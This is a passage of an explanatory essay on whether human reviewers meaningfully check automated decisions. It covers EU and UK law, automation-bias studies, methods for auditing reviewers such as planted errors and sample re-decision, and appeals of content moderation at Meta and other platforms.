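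The EU's Court of Justice also narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A bank employee who signs the refusal therefore does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the ruling as treating a human who formally made the final choice as if she could only have let the process run. They think SCHUFA could have avoided the problem with more human interaction along the way. That seems optimistic, because a loan officer who is involved at several points can defer to the score at each of them. Later cases will have to settle how much reliance counts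 as strong.

The text of Article 22 may change. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour and a critic of the plan, the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that a draft compromise among national governments appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, White reported a day later in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

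Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but changed its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, provided they inform the people affected and let them make their case, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so having an official click to approve it shouldn't be enough to escape the rules. Agencies also have less reason to pretend that a human decided, because admitting to automation now requires them to provide safeguards rather than find an exception. Whether the change helps people whose payments have already stopped depends on how well those safeguards work.

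### What the AI Act adds

Under the EU's AI Act, duties depend mainly on what a system is for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises two articles on human oversight of these systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this work to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

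A deployer therefore gains much less from a nominal human reviewer than under Article 22, because the duties apply with or without one. Some systems that do little to influence a decision are exempt, but Bauer reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person who can't in fact overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk class.

None of this binds Maria's agency yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 and calls for Commission guidelines on how to apply them. Even after that date, a program that only compares names by a fixed rule might not count as AI, in which case the Act would not help her.

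Enforcement will also be difficult. A regulator can easily check that an agency appointed a reviewer and sent him on a course, but it is much harder to check that he would notice a false match. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, concludes that if anything determines whether human oversight is real until late 2027, it will be contracts.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

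Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. These proportions don't represent policy worldwide, because he deliberately included ten documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information.

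Green compared these hopes with research on how people behave. He concluded that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and that their overrides usually make decisions worse. Police in London who reviewed live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man based on a match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

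Judges often override algorithms, as they did in Kentucky. In several American jurisdictions, they frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green counts this as evidence that discretion does harm. The racial disparity supports him, but it is harder to tell whether the detentions themselves were mistakes, because wrongful detentions rarely come to light.

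Most of the controlled evidence comes from aviation and medicine and predates current AI systems. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% complied, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. In a 2023 study, which the EDPS briefing also describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Accuracy fell at every level of experience, though less experienced radiologists followed the AI more. A 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more likely to miss a problem when the automation gave no alert, so hiring experienced people isn't a dependable remedy.

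Bauer cites another 2023 study, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. This doesn't show that the AI made the clinicians worse. Suppose they had made 100 errors alone and 44 with the AI, including 20 from following its bad advice. Automation bias would then account for 45.5% of the errors made with AI, even though the total had fallen by more than half. In those 20 cases, however, the clinician's sign-off would not have protected the patient from the AI's mistake.

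Newer systems may make review harder. AI agents carry out many steps on their own and ask a user to approve some of them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They also argue that people who rely on automation for long enough lose the skills they need to check it. Theirs is a position paper, and its evidence on agents includes developers' accounts of their own experience, so it doesn't establish how often tired reviewers let serious errors through. The concern about skill dates back to at least 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that a more capable machine leaves its operator less prepared to take over.

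### What a low override rate can show

In the 2010s, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but reportedly did so in fewer than 1% of cases. This looks like rubber-stamping, and Green notes that under some official guidance, a system's decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often.

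The override rate alone can't establish that. Take two invented offices that each review 10,000 outputs:

| | Office with accurate software | Office with poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers corrected | 80 | 80 |
| Right outputs that reviewers changed by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 30 | 1,930 |

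Reviewers in the first office catch 80% of the errors and those in the second catch 4%, yet their override rates are identical. The rate becomes informative once someone has an independent estimate of the software's error rate. Since reviewers can't correct more errors than they make overrides,

share of errors caught ≤ override rate / error rate

Clerks who changed 1% of the Polish profiles caught at most a fifth of the errors if 5% of the profiles were wrong, but could have caught them all if only 0.5% were wrong. Finding the error rate requires deciding a sample of cases again. Auditors can also test reviewers directly. Some corrections never appear as overrides, for example when a clerk fixes a wrong date of birth before running the software.

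A target for overrides would be a poor fix. Suppose the office with accurate software told its reviewers to reject 5% of outputs, and they met the target by picking 500 at random. On average, they would correct five wrong decisions and overturn 495 correct ones, leaving 590 wrong decisions instead of the 100 that would have remained if they had approved everything.

### Should the agency have to prove that review works?

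Green proposes that legislators stop accepting a human reviewer as a safeguard by default. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing. It would have to show that the use is acceptable, since Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police. It would then have to consider how reliable the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual judgment. Where the algorithm is reliable and little judgment is needed, Green would let it make most decisions, and he warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. Where the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgment, humans should decide alone. In mixed cases, humans should decide unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

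If the agency plans to combine the two, it must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the system. Maria's agency might give caseworkers old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, some with the match score and some without, and compare their mistakes. If the score did not improve their decisions, the agency could not use it that way. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report before the system went live. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the city council's approval, after a public meeting, before using surveillance technology.

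This would put the burden on the people who choose the system and prevent the kind of reasoning that Green criticises in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is reason to use a score only if it may change a sentence, and in that case the court needed evidence that judges could tell a good score from a bad one.

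Defenders of human review reply that it does catch errors when staff have time, information and authority. Green's own survey includes a case that supports them. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score when they decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and a 2020 evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Supervisors had full discretion over these decisions, and staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them.

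Maria's case is more like this one than like bail. A caseworker who doubts a name match can look up a date of birth, while a judge who doubts a risk score has to make a rival prediction. Some of the most discouraging results may therefore not apply to errors that a reviewer can check against a fact. Access to the right evidence is probably necessary, but it isn't enough, because police officers in London and Detroit could compare a photograph with a face and still accepted bad matches.

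Green's proposal withstands this reply, because an agency whose staff catch errors should be able to demonstrate it. But the reply does count against treating every human check as worthless until it has been tested, and Green doesn't want agencies simply to remove their reviewers and let the algorithms run. The harder problem is that a test may not match the job. Caseworkers who catch errors in a trial with five minutes per claim may miss the same errors when 200 claims are waiting. Green would require agencies to keep monitoring how staff use the system after adoption, and an agency that relies on a good trial result should also have to keep to the workload it tested.

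## Tests that show whether reviewers are reviewing

Spanish police use the VioGén system to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like the low override rate in the Polish job centres, that figure alone can't show whether the officers examined the cases. To find out, an organisation needs to know what its reviewers would have decided without the system, or what they do when the system is wrong.

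### The reviewer's answer before the system's

If a caseworker enters his own decision before he sees the system's, comparing it with his final decision shows how far the system moved him. Researchers use the same method. In the experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people make a prediction, see an AI's advice and then make a final decision. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, this format has become standard because researchers can't measure appropriate reliance without a first answer.

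The most revealing cases are those where the reviewer's first answer was right and the system was wrong. Suppose later checks find 30 such claims in a caseworker's log, and in 24 of them he changed his answer to match the system's. He discarded 80% of the correct judgments that could have stopped an error. However, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a reviewer's first answer matches the system's, you can't tell from the log whether he relied on the system.

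Buçinca and colleagues ran an early experiment on whether such a step also improves decisions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people did as follows:

| What people saw | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 49% |
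| AI suggestion and explanation at once | 8% |
| AI suggestion only after deciding, waiting 30 seconds or clicking to see it | 27% |

The 27% combines three designs whose results did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. Across all the questions, people scored 57% with these designs and 56% when they saw the suggestion at once. They probably relied less on the AI's good advice as well as its bad advice.

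A later experiment in radiology, *Who Goes First?* (2022), found a similar result. Participants who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task. Reviewers at a benefits agency might take longer, because a radiologist has to look at the scan anyway, while a caseworker who now approves in ten seconds would have to start opening payroll records.

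Reviewers can defeat the check by entering a guess at the software's answer. Maria's caseworker receives only claims that the software recommends stopping, so he knows its answer before he opens the file and can enter "stop" every time. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in claims that the software had cleared.

### Planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fictional threats into their X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals. The software immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor says this keeps screeners alert, but gives no figures.

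A benefits agency could do the same with old claims that the software had matched to the wrong person. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases, of which 20 are planted errors, and catches eight. His estimated detection rate is 8/20, or 40%. The standard error, which measures how much luck could move that figure, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.11

Two standard errors either side give a range of roughly 20% to 60%, so a colleague who caught 12 of the 20 may be no better. Narrowing the range to five points either side would take about 370 planted errors, or more than 90 working days at 200 cases a day with the same share planted. Testing 20 reviewers with 20 planted errors each would give the agency a fair estimate of the office's average much sooner, but would not show which reviewers are weak.

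The detection rate also helps to estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose the reviewer overrode 12 live claims, and a later check confirmed that the software was wrong in all 12. If he catches 40% of real errors too, the live claims contained about 30 errors and he missed about 18. If the detection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the total could be as high as 60 (at 20%) or as low as 20 (at 60%).

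Planting errors to test a reviewer only works if they are as hard to spot as the real ones. If every planted claim has a birth date that is wrong by 40 years, and most real mismatches involve women of similar age, the reviewer could catch all the planted errors and miss nearly all the others. Old mistakes make more realistic tests than invented ones, but the agency can only reuse mistakes that somebody found. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted claims, for instance because those claims have no earlier correspondence on file.

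Planting errors gives reviewers more reason to look for them. If 1% of live outputs are wrong and the agency adds another 2%, reviewers see three times as many errors, so the detection rate measured in a test week may fall once the planting stops. Reviewing 20 planted errors at five minutes a claim takes 100 minutes, and someone has to remove them before the agency sends any letters.

### Re-deciding a sample

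Planted errors test only for mistakes that the agency thought of. To find others, it can have someone decide a random sample of real cases again without seeing the original decision. The sample has to include cases where the reviewer agreed with the automated decision, because those cases contain the errors that reviewers missed.

Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a US advisory body, explain that an agency can sample some categories more heavily and still get a representative picture. Suppose reviewers agreed with 9,900 of 10,000 outputs and overrode 100:

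| | Decisions | Decided again | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 9,900 | 150 | 6 | 396 |
| Overrides | 100 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

Scaling each row up separately gives 416 wrong decisions in 10,000, or about 4%. The sample's own error rate, 16 in 200 or 8%, is too high because the sample contains far too many overrides. If each sound override corrected a wrong output, reviewers caught 80 errors and let 396 through, a detection rate of about 17%. The 396 is very rough because it is based on only six errors in 150 decisions, and the true number could be anywhere from about 180 to 840.

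Deciding 200 claims again takes about two working days and does little for people outside the sample. ACUS (2021), which commissioned the draft report, says quality assurance isn't mainly meant to correct individual cases. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) suggests AI tools could let agencies check every decision. That might help with missing documents or faulty reasoning, but a checking program that used the same payroll data could repeat Maria's false match.

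### How to meet a quality score without better decisions

Whoever checks the sample also decides what counts as an error. The best evidence on how that can go wrong comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges hear veterans' appeals against decisions on their benefits. The Board faced the same problem of checking people who decide large numbers of cases, though its judges were not reviewing software.

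For nearly 15 years, the Board had staff attorneys review a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases to test whether this led to fewer appeals or reversals. Because the drafts were chosen at random, they could compare reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones, and they found no appreciable effect on either outcome.

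One reason was lenient marking. Two of the researchers report in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the reviewing court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them. The Board meanwhile reported accuracy of 91–95%. Its judges had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, typically with thousands of pages of exhibits. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed."

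The programme was also supposed to help judges correct errors and to report an accuracy rate, and these aims conflicted. If 30 of 100 drafts contain errors, an attorney who flags all 30 gives the judges 30 chances to correct them but reports an accuracy rate of 70%. An attorney who flags only six reports 94%. Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further and argue that the Board used it to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Ames had been the Board's chief of quality review.

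Some of the same problems remained years later. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, gives the Board's accuracy rate for appeals under its newer procedure as 91.9% in fiscal year 2022. Attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts, but they counted an error only if most of them and their chief agreed it was "undebatable". Judges could ignore the attorneys' memos, and the Board did not track whether anyone corrected the errors. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed.

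The 91.9% and the 80% could both be correct. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, and a case the court sends back is not necessarily one the veteran should have won. About three-quarters of the court's reasons concerned the adequacy of the Board's explanations, a standard that Board officials called subjective. The one-sixth figure is harder to explain away, because the attorneys and the court reviewed the same decisions. A larger sample would not have helped, since the Board already claimed a margin of error of about 1.5 points for its annual score.

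Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend checking the quality team's scores against court outcomes. If courts send back decisions the team passed as often as decisions it never reviewed, the agency may need to reconsider its standard. They also suggest having team members mark each other's work and publishing the exact criteria. A regulator could ask for all of this without re-deciding any cases.

### Reasons for agreeing

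Organisations often ask reviewers to explain only their overrides, which makes agreeing easier. In the earlier example of a caseworker protected from blame for overrides, having to write a reason raised his threshold for overriding from 0.5 to 0.8. If he also has to write a reason for agreeing, and it takes as much effort, the threshold returns to 0.5.

A reason is useful only if someone else can check it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, proposes that every consequential choice come with a statement of what would have reversed it. Maria's caseworker might write, "Same date of birth on both records; I would have rejected the match if they differed." An auditor who opened the two records would see at once that the dates don't match. "Approved, high match score" gives the auditor much less to test.

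Lumbroso uses felony sentencing in Virginia to show what can happen when decision-makers don't have to give reasons. Judges who saw the same risk score used their discretion in racially patterned ways, and the state did not require them to record their grounds in a form that others could assess. The pattern became visible only in a later statistical study. There is little evidence yet that written reasons would prevent this. Lumbroso's successful cases are mostly illustrations from the author's own software projects.

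Writing reasons for 200 claims a day, at 30 seconds each, would take a caseworker 100 minutes, and a hurried caseworker will paste the same sentence into every file. Typing the date of birth from the payroll record would be quicker and would at least require opening the record.

### Two reviewers for one case

The EDPS describes two ways of getting a second opinion. In sequential review, the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, each decides without knowing the other's answer. Parallel review is the better test, because a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has signed off on a decision can approve it without checking it.

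If two reviewers each miss 60% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 36% of errors will get past both. If they miss the same errors, perhaps because neither can see an address, the second reviewer adds nothing. Two reviewers who always agree may therefore both be wrong, so their agreement rate measures consistency rather than accuracy.

In an article for Stanford Law School, Ho and Elias describe an experiment in which they randomly assigned half the food safety inspectors in King County, Washington, to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague, taking turns to lead inspections and scoring violations independently. According to Stanford Lawyer, they cited more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite any, so the group became more consistent, but that doesn't prove that the extra citations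 were correct.

Having two people review the same case doubles the work, so an agency would probably do it only for a small random sample. It would also have to keep the two reviewers from conferring before they decide. Disagreements should go to a third person automatically, because reviewers may not seek another opinion themselves. In *Who Goes First?*, participants who had committed to an answer were less likely to consult a colleague when the AI disagreed with them.

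### Caseload limits

Without a cap on cases, which is not itself a test, the other checks may only measure how rushed reviewers are. At five minutes a claim, a caseworker can read 96 records in eight hours. If the agency's logs show a caseworker approving 200 claims a day, a regulator can conclude that the caseworker didn't read most of the records.

In 2013 the US Social Security Administration capped its judges at 960 decisions a year as part of an effort to improve quality. Ho, Marcus and Ray report the cap but not its separate effect. Much of their evidence on time pressure comes from the people who work under that pressure. In 2008, for example, 65% of US asylum officers told government auditors they lacked enough time to decide cases thoroughly.

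If the agency capped Maria's caseworker at 96 claims a day instead of 200, it would need roughly twice as many caseworkers, or people would wait longer for a decision. The agency could also keep to the cap but give him only the hardest claims, and he could still approve all 96 in a quarter of an hour. The agency would need to plant errors or check a sample of his decisions to find out whether he uses the extra time.

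### The objection that checks add work and distrust

Reviewers have reasons to dislike these tests. In Faas, Kerstan and colleagues' *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), subject experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Quality programmes can also be used for purposes other than checking quality. In the early 1980s, a Social Security programme called the Bellmon Review singled out judges who were inclined to grant benefits. It led to litigation and a political backlash that ended it.

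The extra work can be modest, though. With 96 claims a day, two planted errors and five claims for a second opinion would take about 35 minutes, or 7% of a shift. That costs far less than giving reviewers time to read the records, and an agency that won't pay for that time has little reviewing to test.

Distrust is the more serious problem, and it depends largely on what the agency does with the results. Choosing cases at random, whatever the outcome, avoids the main fault of the Bellmon Review. Ho, Marcus and Ray also recommend telling people when a check finds nothing wrong. A score of eight out of 20 is too uncertain to justify disciplining anyone, but if most of the office misses the same planted claim, managers should examine the screen and the workload. Reviewers may even welcome some checks, since the experts in the grading study wanted more exchange with their peers.

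Without such checks, the people an agency has wrongly refused must find its mistakes themselves. Marcus and Engstrom (2026) make a similar point about American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They argue that due process should cover how courts manage and check their decisions, as well as the rights of litigants who are able to exercise them.

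## Appeals inside online platforms

Online platforms receive millions of complaints about wrong decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to run an appeal process and publish figures on it, so there is more evidence about these appeals than about most others.

### From notice to restoration

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 she learned that Meta, which owns both platforms, had flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin (2026) recounts her case in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*.

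An appeal starts with a notice in which the platform explains what it has done and why. The user complains, and software or a person reviews the decision. If the user wins, the platform restores the post or account and should cancel any *strike*, a penalty point that counts towards a ban. The platform may then look for the cause of the mistake, such as a badly written rule or a wrong entry on a blocking list, and correct it. Users usually can't see whether the cause has been corrected.

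Under the DSA, users can complain to a platform for free, and the platform may not rely on automation alone to decide the complaint. A user who loses can still go to court or to a certified dispute settlement body outside the platform.

In March, Meta said it would give AI more power over bans and appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work. A Meta spokesman told the *Times* that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about.

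Even if first decisions improve by that much, people who appeal could end up worse off. Suppose human moderators wrongly ban 100 people, all 100 appeal, and a second person catches half of the mistakes, so 50 people stay banned. Software that makes 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly ban 87 people. If they all appeal, but the appeal only runs similar software on the same information, 80 of them might stay banned.

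### What a platform gains by reversing itself

A platform that restores an account keeps a customer and may avoid an outside dispute or bad press. But someone has to review the appeal, and if the account is later used to cause harm, the platform will have to explain why it restored it after a second review. Each reversal also adds to the number of mistakes the platform reports.

Suppose a human review costs 2 euros. If 40% of appeals are justified, the platform pays 5 euros for each account it rightly restores. If only 5% are justified, it pays 40 euros. A platform that considers only its own finances will pay for human review when the average account is worth more to it than the cost of restoring one. This calculation leaves out the user's loss, even if she earned her living through the account.

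Publicity can change the outcome. After hackers seized her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. According to Constantin, nothing worked until the *Times* intervened.

Platforms can also save money by limiting complaints. The DSA lets them suspend people who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" ones. Maynard counts about 1.65 million such suspensions by very large platforms in the second half of 2025, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Some limit is probably necessary, because anyone can flood a free service. But the rule lets a platform judge whether complaints about its own decisions are unfounded.

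### How many appeals succeed

In the first two years of the DSA's appeal right, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms and conditions, which they write and can change, rather than the law.

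Newer figures come from the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Maynard's compilation puts reversals, including partial ones, at 17.7 million of 45.3 million decided complaints, or 39.1%. The rates for individual services vary widely:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
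| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The 30% and 39% figures cover different periods and may cover different sets of platforms, so the increase doesn't show that platforms are making more mistakes or becoming more generous. The European Commission explains that, until July 2025, reports also differed in format and categories, and the largest platforms reported on different periods. The first reports using a common template appeared in February 2026.

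Even on that template, the total leaves out Google Search, which reported no outcomes. The combined rate would be 28% if Google Search had rejected all its complaints and 56% if it had accepted them all.

SHEIN's reversal rate is almost ten times YouTube's, but the gap could have causes other than the accuracy of their first decisions. An online shop may remove a listing because a safety document is missing and restore it when the seller sends one, while a video platform may receive many appeals from people who plainly broke a rule. YouTube's rate would also be low if its appeal reviews tended to repeat the errors in its first decisions. Services also define complaints differently, and some report on advertising separately.

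Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". Self-grading is a weakness because a platform that wrongly rejects more appeals reports a lower rate. The rate also omits everyone who never appealed, as it did for Maria's agency.

Platforms sometimes revise the numbers in their transparency reports after publication. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced a February version on 1 April. Researchers can now compare the reports with a public database of moderation decisions because, according to the European Commission, both use the same categories. The comparison can reveal inconsistent counts, but not whether a platform was right to reject an appeal.

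### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta also has a second level of appeal, the Oversight Board. This group of outside experts has taken cases since 2020 and reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta pays for the Board. In 2024 the company committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to fund the Board through 2028, Reuters reported.

Meta's funding for the Oversight Board goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back after an unwelcome ruling, although it can decide not to add more. The Board also relies on Meta for information and for some of its cases. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Carozza welcomed Meta's promise to keep referring difficult cases and answering questions about them.

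The Oversight Board can't hear every appeal. It favours cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, so a person with an ordinary wrongful removal has little chance of a hearing. Selection alone may be enough to get a decision reversed. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes "summary" decisions, in which Meta reverses its original decision once the Board has chosen the case. In one from 2026, Meta restored an educational video about anatomy after the Board raised the user's appeal.

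Meta must follow the Oversight Board's ruling on a particular post, but it only has to reply to the Board's recommendations about its rules and systems. From 2020 to 2025 the Board made more than 300 recommendations and Meta implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. This percentage weights a small change of wording the same as a change to the software that removes posts.

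### The cartoon that stayed on the list

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains how the removal happened.

Meta keeps *Media Matching Service banks*, which are lists of images that its reviewers have judged to break a rule. The software converts each image into a string of data, called a hash, and looks for matches among new posts, old posts or both. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta said that two reviewers had to agree before an image was added to that kind of bank, but this didn't prevent the mistake.

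The software then removed the cartoon wherever it found a match. In all, 215 users appealed, and in 210 cases (98%) reviewers agreed that the image broke no rule. Meta restored those 210 posts but left the cartoon in the bank, so the software could go on removing copies. The Colombian user was evidently one of the five who lost. On that user's appeal, Meta decided that the cartoon didn't break the rule on dangerous organisations after all, but did break the one on inciting violence.

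The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at around the time the user's post came down. When the Board asked about the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the entry, and the Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing it. Meta then acknowledged the mistake, restored the remaining posts and cancelled the strikes that came with the removals.

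Appeals brought 210 correct answers into the company without correcting the list. The reviewer handling an appeal had to decide whether to restore one post, and a user who got that post back had little reason to pursue the matter. The person who took it to the Board was someone whose appeal had failed. If every appeal had succeeded, the cartoon might have stayed in the bank for longer. (Unpublished tribunal rulings can leave a benefits scheme running in much the same way.)

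The number of posts removed is not public because Meta barred the Board from publishing it. If one affected user in 100 appealed, there were 21,500 removals, and successful appeals reversed fewer than 1% of them. Deleting one entry from the bank would have prevented further removals, and searching for past matches would have found the posts of users who never appealed.

### Making appeals correct the cause

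The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked images that lead to many successful appeals, set time limits for removing wrong entries, and publish error rates for each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta partly agreed to the first recommendation. It said more teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an image so that staff can check it again. The pause follows a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to failed appeals is high enough.

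Suppose the breaker trips when at least eight of the first ten appeals succeed. With a 98% success rate, the cartoon would almost certainly have tripped it after ten appeals instead of staying in the bank through 215. If reviewers wrongly grant 5% of appeals and their mistakes are unrelated, an image that belongs in the bank has about a two in a billion chance of tripping it. A mass appeal alone couldn't trip it either, because only successful appeals count.

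A breaker fails if too few people appeal, or if the review of an appeal relies on the same faulty list. Meta told the Board that its banks can provide guidance to reviewers looking at banked content. A reviewer who sees that an image is already on a list of forbidden material may reject the appeal for that reason, and the low success rate will then make the entry look correct.

On time limits, Meta said that some established banks already flag images with high appeal rates for possible review within 48 hours, but that each bank would keep its own standard. It refused to publish error rates for each policy, arguing that later stages may correct earlier errors and that the figures would not accurately reflect the whole system. That is a fair reason to publish the final error rate as well, but a weak one for withholding the banks' rate, since in this case the later stages produced the right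 answer 210 times and the bank still didn't change.

### A justified ban and 750 complaints

In 2026 the Board ruled for the first time on the permanent disabling of an account, though it had earlier reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Meta's platforms. The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third insulted her with a sexual slur. Two others attacked politicians with an anti-gay slur and showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport.

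Meta did not review the threats promptly. The journalist complained to people she knew at the company, who escalated the matter twice. The first time, staff removed only the post with the slur against her. The second time, they found the threats and banned the account, which was close to the number of strikes that leads to an automatic ban. Meta itself then referred the case to the Board.

The Oversight Board upheld the ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026) because the threats were severe and credible, but it criticised Meta's process. A journalist had needed personal contacts to get help, and the delay had deprived the account holder of earlier warnings that might have changed his behaviour. Two of Meta's public pages gave different thresholds for a 30-day restriction on posting, one five strikes and the other ten. On Instagram, the main penalty short of a ban was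 losing the ability to livestream, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers have.

More than 750 public comments met the Oversight Board's terms for submission, mostly from people who had lost their own accounts. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said their appeals were rejected within moments. One commenter, whose comment the Board published, had no case number that anyone could use to trace the decision. The comments can't establish how often Meta bans people wrongly, since people with a grievance were the most likely to write. But they describe similar failures from many places, and the Board had been receiving such complaints since 2020 without the authority to take them as appeals.

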